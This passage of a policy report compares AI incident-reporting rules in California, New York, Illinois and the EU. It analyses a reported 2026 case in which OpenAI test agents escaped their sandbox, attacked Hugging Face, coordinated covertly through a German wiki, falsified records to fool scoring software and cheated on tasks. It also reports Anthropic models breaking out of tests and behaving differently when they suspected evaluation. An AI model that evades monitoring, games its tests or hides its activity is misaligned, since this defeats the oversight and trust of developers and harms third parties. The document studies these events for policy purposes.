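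The first summary may not reveal much more. So few companies train models of this size that even a sentence about one incident could identify the developer, so officials may leave out nearly everything except the total. A total of zero would be as hard to interpret as the lack of reports on most AI medical devices, and it could also mean that failures had fallen below the threshold. SB 53 doesn't require the state to publish anything about the internal-use summaries either, although New York and Illinois can include any information they consider relevant to the safety of frontier models.

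California's incident count could also become incomplete if a federal reporting rule appears. California, New York and Illinois would all let a company comply by following an equivalent federal rule, even one that doesn't require it to report to the state. Only New York requires the company to send it a copy of each federal report. Ziosi (2026) observes in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing SB 53 have consequences well beyond the state, and a first summary with little detail would set a poor precedent for New York and Illinois.

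### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities in the country where they happened. High-risk systems include those used in listed areas such as hiring, credit and emergency dispatch, and AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

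- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The supplier must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", meaning a breach of EU law that harms people's interests on a large scale.

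Suppose an AI system for emergency calls ranks a heart attack as a low priority, and the caller dies before an ambulance arrives. The supplier must report the incident as soon as it suspects that its system contributed to the death. Under Article 73, the 10 days can also start, where applicable, when the system's user, here the ambulance service, becomes aware of the incident. Suppliers should therefore find it harder than American carmakers do to benefit from not knowing about an incident.

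The supplier may send an incomplete report first and a complete one later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause. AI companies update their products often, and without this rule, an update made in good faith could destroy the best evidence of what went wrong. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the European Commission immediately.

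If an AI medical device kills a patient, the manufacturer reports the death under medical device law. For these devices, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. The same limit applies to suppliers in listed areas who already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. This avoids duplicate reports, but anyone who wants to count deaths involving AI in the EU will have to combine records from several systems.

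Breaches of fundamental rights may be the hardest category of incident to report. A hiring tool can mark down thousands of applicants from one ethnic group without any of them finding out. Nobody will notice unless the supplier or employer compares results across groups. A supplier that does this and finds a problem then has to report what may be its own breach of the law. The testing model predicts that companies will look for problems least in this situation.

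The AI Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. In *AI Act* (2025), the Commission announced draft guidance and a reporting template almost eight weeks late and invited comments until 7 November. The draft defines terms, gives practical examples, and explains how the Article 73 duty fits with other reporting laws. Sidhu and colleagues criticised the template for leaving "end date" undefined.

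Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). Those duties are in Chapter III of the Act, along with the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so its starting date may not have moved. This probably makes no practical difference, because Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules take effect. Regulators are therefore unlikely to receive reports under Article 73 before December 2027.

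### General-purpose models in the EU

Article 55 separately requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents, and to report relevant information and possible corrective measures to the EU AI Office "without undue delay". The Omnibus didn't postpone this duty. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

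The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns that phrase into deadlines. Developers can choose whether to sign the Code. Those that don't sign still have to report, but they have no fixed number of days. For those that do, the time runs from when they become aware of their model's involvement:

| Result | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
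| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The five-day category is the main difference from the American laws, because companies must report these incidents even if nobody is injured. It includes self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its weights somewhere the developer doesn't control.

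The Code also calls for much more information about causes. The developer must describe the chain of events and identify the model, the harm and the people affected. It must also provide a root cause analysis that covers the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. The developer must report any related pattern its monitoring has found, such as a series of near misses. It must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. A regulator could learn from these reports why a failure happened, which is rarely possible with the American reports.

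The Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This somewhat reduces a company's risk in filing such a detailed report, but it doesn't grant immunity. The AI Office can still act on the facts in the report, and people who were harmed can still try to obtain those facts in court.

### The AI Office's power to ask

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the AI Office can require a developer to hand over information without waiting for a report. This includes the documentation the Act obliges the developer to keep and anything else the Office needs to assess compliance. The Office may begin with an informal discussion. A formal request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what the Office wants and by when, and set out the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. These fines can reach 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever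 is higher.

The power to enforce these rules took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Office made its first requests on 24 August. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable power to question a company about a report that seems incomplete or an event the company never reported.

The Office can request records of failures that a company decided were not serious incidents. It could also ask how much a model is used, such as the number of tasks an agent has carried out, if that is relevant to compliance. But its staff have to know enough to ask, and a company can't hand over the results of tests it never ran. Developers may also write less down once they know that the Office can demand internal documents. The Act limits this by requiring them to evaluate their models and document the results, though they still have some choice over how thoroughly they look for failures.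 Confidentiality rules apply to the companies' answers, so the requests may inform regulators but not researchers.

### The regimes compared

| | Three state laws | EU, high-risk systems (Article 73) | EU, general-purpose models (Article 55 and the Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model's deception of its developer | Death, other serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches |
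| Near misses | Some cases of deception | Not covered | Some security breaches; others only if related to a serious incident |
| Causal detail | A short statement | An investigation and risk assessment | The chain of events and a root cause analysis |
| Follow-up | Optional | A complete report if the first was incomplete, and corrective action | Updates at least every four weeks, then a final report |
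| Public access | An annual summary, without names | No duty to publish reports | No duty to publish reports |
| Maximum penalty for not reporting | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois | Set by each member state | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Neither the EU's reporting rules nor the states' are broader in every case. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt, a developer that has signed the Code must report the theft within five days, but no state requires a report. If a model secretly disables its developer's monitoring and causes no harm, the states may require a report, but the EU probably doesn't. Only the EU will require companies to report a hiring tool that discriminates, once its rules on high-risk systems apply.

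The European reports should contain much better evidence about causes, but the public may see even less of it than in California, where the state must produce a summary. None of these laws requires the authorities to publish enough for researchers to compare developers or work out how often a type of failure occurs.

### Are the thresholds too high?

Supporters of narrow thresholds can argue that broad ones create more work. Filling in California's form takes little time, but companies first have to decide which events to report. AI agents constantly do small things nobody asked for, such as installing extra software, and New York's original reference to autonomous behaviour might have required companies to assess each one. The authorities would also have to read the reports. If they received 20,000 a year and spent two hours on each, they would need more than 20 full-time reviewers, and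 a serious report could wait behind thousands of trivial ones. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow set of harms partly for this reason.

Collecting reports of near misses could also create a security risk, because each report describes a weakness and a state office with thousands of them would be an attractive target for hackers.

The main argument against narrow thresholds is that the events they cover are so rare that officials will learn almost nothing from them. Suppose, for illustration, that reportable catastrophes happen on average once every ten years. The chance of seeing none in the first three years is then 74%. If the danger doubles, the chance is still 55%. After three years without a report, officials would therefore have very little evidence about whether the danger had doubled. They could detect the change much sooner from near misses, which are more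 frequent. The same problem exists for any event that is rare enough.

The objection about workload is weaker for frontier developers because there are few of them, they are large, and most already monitor their models. A law could also limit reports, as New York first did, to events that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The need for secrecy is a reason to protect the reports and restrict who reads them, but it doesn't justify keeping a theft from the regulator, since the thieves already know about it.

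A reasonable compromise would require full reports on thefts of model weights and on serious failures of control, whether or not they hurt anyone, and regular counts of less serious events, such as how many times a developer's agents tried to get around a safeguard, along with how many tasks they carried out in the same period. Experience with vehicles suggests that the developer with the best monitoring would report the most events, as Tesla did with crashes, and that developers would have some freedom to decide what counted as an attempt, as companies did with disengagements. Regulators would need to know how each company detects these events before comparing the totals, and publishing a ranking of companies would be a mistake.

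California has no routine process for reconsidering its threshold for reporting incidents. Its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but this requirement doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident. New York and Illinois must include any recommended changes to their laws in their annual reports.

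*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 didn't apply to the July 2026 breach involving OpenAI's models, an omission that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls a mistake. OpenAI wants California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In November, the state announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Stricter standards alone would not bring in more incident reports, because the harm requirements are written into the statute and the legislature would have to amend them.

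## The OpenAI and Hugging Face breach under each reporting rule

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to a few accounts on other companies' services. The case is useful for comparing reporting rules because the same facts came before a California agency, the EU AI Office, investigators in two states and a team of outside researchers.

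### Who learned what, and when

Some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs two months earlier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a team there noticed in late May that agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 5 July the security team began responding to an outage that the agents had caused, but the leaders in charge didn't know how significant the messages were. Tests resumed within days, and the attack on Hugging Face followed.

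Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous agent had carried out the attack. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events and had informed the police, but it didn't know whose model was responsible.

An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents' activity, and the next day the company connected it to Hugging Face. On 21 July OpenAI announced its involvement, naming only Hugging Face as a victim (OpenAI, 2026). A week later Reuters reported that the agents had also accessed systems at Modal Labs, a cloud company, and Fortune (2026) confirmed this. The same day, OpenAI added that its models had used four accounts on four other services, and a few more accounts during other tests.

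OpenAI also told the EU AI Office. TechTimes' *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* reports that, according to a Commission official, OpenAI did so before going public. If so, European officials knew at most about a day before the public did, because OpenAI had only made the connection on 20 July.

In a conference talk on 5 August, two OpenAI employees traced the origins of the breach to 7 May, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026). Three weeks later, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, released a 91-page analysis the same day.

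### Why California didn't require a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told state legislators on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the law's fourth category, a model's deception of its developer, could have applied. In July, Arnold and Llerena had examined each element of that category and found all of them uncertain.

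**Deception of the developer.** The models tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen information, which looks deceptive, but they may simply have been using every means available. In July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether they had tried to hide what they did. The August inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that agents had falsified parts of their own activity records in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The falsifications were small and were mostly aimed at fooling the software that scored the test. SB 53 doesn't settle whether fooling a developer's software counts as deceiving the developer.

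**Getting around controls or monitoring.** The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but mainly by exploiting security flaws. Their attempts to falsify records are closer to what the law describes.

Arnold and Llerena think the law's exception for tests arguably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. But KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes this kind of test. The law's wording exempts only tests designed to bring out the deceptive behaviour, which favours Arnold and Llerena's reading.

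**A materially increased catastrophic risk** is the hardest element to satisfy. The losses were limited, and Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's abilities also raise the harm it could do. But OpenAI later called the breach a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents without proper safeguards can take dangerous actions no human directed. A company could believe that and still deny that one incident "materially" raised the risk of a catastrophe.

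Snow's conclusion is defensible, but it looked stronger on 10 August than after the inquiry was published on 26 August. If the 15 days ran from 20 July, OpenAI had until 4 August to decide whether to report, and by then the outside researchers had spent only two days at its offices. Arnold and Llerena object that a reporting duty should produce the information needed to judge such questions, whereas SB 53 requires a company to have the answers before it reports.

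A report under SB 53 would have added little, because OpenAI's announcement of 21 July already contained more than the short statement the law requires, and the state would have kept the report confidential.

### Whether the EU required one

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act applies to the breach. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the breach, but that the duty may not cover future incidents.

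The duty to report serious incidents begins once a company places a model on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model that OpenAI never released. If the duty doesn't cover unreleased models, it omits some of the most capable ones while they may be running with fewer safeguards.

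That argument doesn't fully settle this case, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which wasn't an internal-only model, also took part. In a shorter post about the inquiry, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. OpenAI says that Sol agents copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Sol's part alone could have created a duty to report. The Act would be harder to apply to an incident that involved only unreleased models.

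OpenAI reported the breach, so nobody had to settle whether it was required to. Its report isn't public. On 24 August, the AI Office began sending requests for information to more than 30 companies, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The AI Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic because it judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews.

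Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about the number of incidents suggests that the Commission still lacked a reliable count four months after the breach. Unlike California's emergency office, the Commission has the legal power to get a count, but the public has seen only its questions.

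### What the outside researchers could examine

OpenAI invited two METR employees and one from Redwood to investigate. They first spent two days at OpenAI and questioned whether the data they had received were complete. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and gave them a fuller set. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files. This was far more than any of the compulsory reports would contain.

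OpenAI said in July that the models carried out the attack to get the solutions to their test, but the inquiry by Wijk and colleagues later found that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could trick it. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks. OpenAI's analysis supports this, since 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from the 22% that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Other developers can use this finding by checking their own tests for impossible tasks.

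Enough is known to estimate roughly what share of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 exchanged messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 3.5% of the agents took part. That figure combines several models, and the rate for the internal model alone could be much higher.

OpenAI limited the researchers' inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. The warning signs in May fell outside that period, as did the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach, and the quality of the company's investigation and planned fixes. The researchers therefore couldn't examine whether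 OpenAI should have acted sooner.

OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. They also admit that, while drafting and negotiating redactions, their worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their substantive findings.

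Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) that these terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. The researchers had agreed not to investigate the company's behaviour, so his criticism is fair on that point. It is too harsh about the agents' behaviour, since the researchers had raw records and corrected the company's account.

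California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the breach, and the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) mentions another in Alabama. Neither state appears to have published any findings.

### The German website

On 4 September, Seetharaman and Satter reported an earlier incident in the Reuters article *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. From May, OpenAI agents had used DseWiki, a little-used German programming wiki that anyone can edit, to exchange messages about cheating on tasks and avoiding detection. Two outside researchers found more than 15,000 of the agents' edits in late August while searching the internet for this kind of activity. The site's moderators had begun deleting the pages in June, so people outside OpenAI had noticed something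 at least two months before anyone publicly explained it.

OpenAI had known for weeks, according to Reuters' sources. Some of them said legal advisers were among those who resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged one. The company confirmed the incident the next day, arguing that it resembled others it had already disclosed and that the industry has no standard for reporting them. It promised a disclosure framework within weeks.

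OpenAI wrote in August that agents sometimes left notes for each other on external systems. But it didn't name the site, so nobody could check its claim or count the edits. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, says the company refused to answer.

The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report about the wiki but wouldn't say when it arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay". Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the law required a report, because agents filled a dormant wiki with messages, which falls far short of serious harm to property. He suggests that OpenAI filed one partly because a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad after the company had promised to disclose more.

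OpenAI didn't file a formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The Commission knew about it and was in contact with the company. OpenAI may have had a good reason to treat the two incidents differently, but the number of reports it files is a poor guide to the number of failures if nobody outside the company can see how it decides which incidents to report.

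Public databases supplied little of the missing information. The OECD's monitor has two entries for the same wiki incident, so a count of entries would include it twice. Software summarised both entries, and both give the wrong year. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the incident to spring 2024, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates it to May 2023. The AI Incident Database's description of the Hugging Face breach, in *Incident 1604*, relies on what OpenAI reported.

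### Where the answers came from

Arnold and Llerena listed questions that the public would need answered to learn from the Hugging Face breach. The table lists some of those questions and a few others, and shows where the first public answer to each came from.

| Question | First public answer | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Whose models were they? | OpenAI | 21 July |
| Were other companies affected? | Reuters, then OpenAI | 28 July |
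| Were there earlier warning signs? | OpenAI employees, at a conference | 5 August |
| Did the agents falsify records? | The METR and Redwood inquiry | 26 August |
| Had OpenAI's agents misused other sites? | Outside researchers, through Reuters | 4 September |
| Were OpenAI's safeguards and response adequate? | No independent answer yet | |

None of these answers first became public through a reporting law, in large part because OpenAI was willing to publish them. It deserves credit for releasing much more than any law required, but it disclosed some things faster than others. It announced its role in the Hugging Face breach a day after discovering it, when Hugging Face had already gone public and brought in forensic specialists and the police. It said nothing for weeks about the wiki, which nobody seemed to be investigating.

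The testing model would predict this, because a company gains less from silence when somebody else is likely to trace the failure to it. A more innocent explanation is that Hugging Face, as a victim, urgently needed to know what had happened, while the wiki suffered little obvious harm.

Anthropic's disclosure is harder to explain by fear of exposure alone. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs after OpenAI's announcement and reported on 30 July that three Claude models had also escaped a test environment. Euronews reported that three outside organisations were affected. Meta disclosed a similar incident at about the same time. OpenAI's announcement probably made both companies think such failures were more likely than they had assumed, and so gave them more reason to search. Polinsky and Shavell's model does not include this benefit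 of disclosure.

### What one case can't settle

Hugging Face was an unusually capable victim. It detected the attack, kept detailed logs and used AI to analyse them within hours. A small business or an individual might never have noticed the attack, and other AI failures, such as a biased hiring tool, don't set off security alerts. The breach therefore probably makes voluntary disclosure look more effective than it is for most AI failures.

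The case also can't show what share of such incidents companies disclose, because the undisclosed ones can't be counted. KQED notes that silence from other developers doesn't mean they had no similar events. Ranking companies by these disclosures would also be a mistake, since Anthropic found its incidents by searching old records and a company that didn't search would have nothing to report.

It is also unclear how a stricter law would have changed OpenAI's behaviour. A duty to report might have led the company to disclose the wiki incident sooner, but it might also have made staff more reluctant to investigate odd messages in May. No one can separate these effects by studying a single company that had little legal obligation to report in its home state.

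### Proposals to change SB 53

A spokesperson for the state's Office of Emergency Services defended the threshold, telling Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. That reasoning supports excluding an ordinary theft of customer records, but it only weakly supports excluding an attack that a developer's own models carried out without instructions, which is close to the loss of control the law was written to address. Governor Newsom's office replied to critics that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change.

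On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a legal duty to disclose hacks by AI agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it began supporting only after Newsom signed it. Under the proposal, described in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, developers would have to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. They would also need stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

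This would cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face, but apparently not the wiki incident, because the site was open to anyone and held no obvious secrets. Emphasizing monitoring is still sensible, since a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. But the amendment would produce evidence for others only if it also required companies to report what they find.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, warning that the cost of new duties could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI made a similar argument against state rules in 2025. This objection is weaker if the duties apply only above SB 53's existing computing threshold, which few small companies reach.

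Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of events that are likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced hacking or biological capabilities, and failures of safety or security. Deception and loss of control would be enough to trigger a report but wouldn't be necessary. Both the breach and the wiki incident would probably qualify. "Unexpected" is a vague standard for a company facing a fine, so they also want an agency to be able to define the details and revise them as it learns.

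OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session, and no amendment to the reporting threshold appears to have passed since.

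## Published transparency reports and safety frameworks

Most of what the public knows about the Hugging Face breach comes from what OpenAI published afterward. The largest AI developers also publish transparency reports when nothing has gone wrong. These describe how a company plans to handle dangerous models, what its tests found and, in Anthropic's case, how much risk it thinks its models pose. California and the EU now require some of these documents, but the companies still decide much of what goes in them.

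### What companies must publish or file

SB 53 requires two kinds of public document. The first is a safety framework, in which a large frontier developer explains how it identifies and limits catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, protects model weights, uses outside assessors, and manages risks from using its own models internally. The company must follow the framework and review it every year. According to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), the company has 30 days to update it after a material change.

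The second is a report that every frontier developer must publish when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report needs little more than the release date, languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. Most major developers already publish a system card for each new model. This is a long document describing the model's abilities, tests and safeguards, and it satisfies the law if it contains the required information.

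California's lawmakers left the quality of these documents to the companies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A company can comply whether it ran two tests or two hundred. It also doesn't have to list the tests it decided against, the requirement that would make skipping a test risky in the testing model.

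According to the same analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030 and made companies publish their risk assessments for models they use internally. Under the final law, companies instead send summaries of those assessments to the state in confidence.

A company can redact a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The full text could be useful after an accident, because an investigator who obtains it can see whether the company already knew about the problem.

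In the EU, developers that sign the Code of Practice send the AI Office a model report when they put a model with systemic risk on the market. The public gets at most a summary. In the report, the company must justify its view that the risks are acceptable, describe its tests and safeguards, and include any reports by independent evaluators. It normally has to update the report on its most capable models at least every six months.

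| Document | Who chooses the content | What the company can withhold | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 safety framework | The company, under ten headings | Trade secrets and security details, with an explanation | Any reader; the attorney general can sue |
| SB 53 release report | The law lists basic facts; the company chooses the risk tests | The same | The same |
| EU model report | The Code sets the topics; the company chooses most of the methods | Almost nothing from the AI Office, but sensitive details from the public summary | The AI Office |
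| System card | The company, beyond what the law requires | Anything the law doesn't require | Any reader, and outside testers the company invites |
| Anthropic's risk report | The company, under its own policy | Whatever it considers sensitive | Any reader, and reviewers who see a fuller version |

California's reports are therefore public but may lack detail, while the EU's fuller reports go to officials and few others will read them. Both systems tie these reports to a model's release, so they may not cover a model that a company only uses internally.

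### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

A published commitment is most useful as evidence if the company states what it will do under a condition outsiders can observe. The first public dispute over SB 53 was about such a commitment.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, about five weeks after California's AI safety law took effect. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The framework calls for special safeguards in high-risk cybersecurity cases, to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place.

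OpenAI answered that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't needed the safeguards. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed to the safety report it had released with the model. Under that report, the safeguards apply only if high cybersecurity risk occurs together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute measures.

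The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him, though he isn't neutral because Encode was one of SB 53's sponsors.

Outsiders could settle part of this dispute using the framework, the risk category, the safety report and OpenAI's answer, which made it fairly clear that the company hadn't treated the safeguards as necessary. They could also judge whether a clarification published with the model should count as part of a framework published earlier. But they could not check whether the model lacked long-range autonomy, because that assessment depended on OpenAI's choice of tests and its staff's judgement.

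California's attorney general could demand more in a lawsuit. In February his office told Nolan that it couldn't comment on investigations or confirm whether one existed. No official finding on the complaint appears to be public ten months later. If the office investigated and found no violation, other companies could still learn from its published reasoning how precisely they have to follow their frameworks.

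The episode also gives companies a reason to promise less. Vague commitments are harder to break than precise ones, so they carry less risk of a $1 million fine. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the law as requiring little more than choosing a safety plan and being honest about it. A company can meet that standard by choosing an easy plan.

Anthropic has a detailed Responsible Scaling Policy, but it wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" to meet its legal duties. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays Calvin's complaint that the second document is weaker and contains no binding provisions on internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility. SB 53 already gives a company room to adapt in a fast-moving field, because it can amend its framework if it publishes the change and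 a justification. Flexibility alone is therefore a weak reason for keeping the stronger promises in a document that the state may be unable to enforce.

### Failures that companies reported themselves

Some of these reports contain a good deal of bad news. Anthropic published two risk reports in 2026. The second, *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August and assesses the danger from the company's models between February and July, including some it hadn't released. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the 186-page report, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (ones that pursue aims their developer didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse. It hadn't noticed the gap at the time, so it later revised an earlier risk estimate.

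In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz picks out other failures, including agents that had access to sensitive resources but ran without monitoring or restrictions, and a production training run in which Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour. He finds these facts alarming and notes that Anthropic didn't have to disclose them. The failures probably would not have counted as critical safety incidents under California law, so a periodic report can cover near misses that an incident-reporting duty leaves out.

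Preparing material for an outside reader can also reveal failures. Anthropic's July search of its test runs found three break-ins by Claude models but missed some records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found these records in August while assembling material for METR, the evaluation group that also took part in the Hugging Face inquiry. The records contained a fourth break-in, from January.

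Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is some reassurance that Anthropic hasn't missed more break-ins, though one of its own models did the reviewing. Dividing four by 481 million would give a misleading incident rate, because most of those runs probably never gave the model a chance to attack anyone. All four incidents happened in tests built by one outside partner, in which a misconfiguration left the models connected to the internet.

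System cards provide numbers more regularly, but readers can't always tell what to conclude from them. Models increasingly recognise tests, and may behave better when they think someone is watching. In March, METR (2026) raised this as a weakness in Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 now reports that in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, readings of the model's internal activity suggested that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice it made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%.

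cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of all audit transcripts. If awareness makes no difference, the rate is also 1% when the model doesn't suspect a test. If awareness suppresses misbehaviour completely in 43% of transcripts, all of it occurs in the other 57%, and the rate there is 1 ÷ 0.57, or about 1.75%. These numbers are invented, and the true correction could be larger if the internal readings miss some awareness. Without an estimate of the effect, a reader can see that the problem is growing but not how far to discount the good results.

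### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic lets METR read fuller versions of its risk reports, so METR can see how the public versions differ from what the company knows.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, gives METR's view of the August report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. They agreed mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. That reason weakens with each new generation of models.

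They were much more critical of the evidence. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A finding of low risk is weak evidence if the method would probably have produced it even if the risk were higher.

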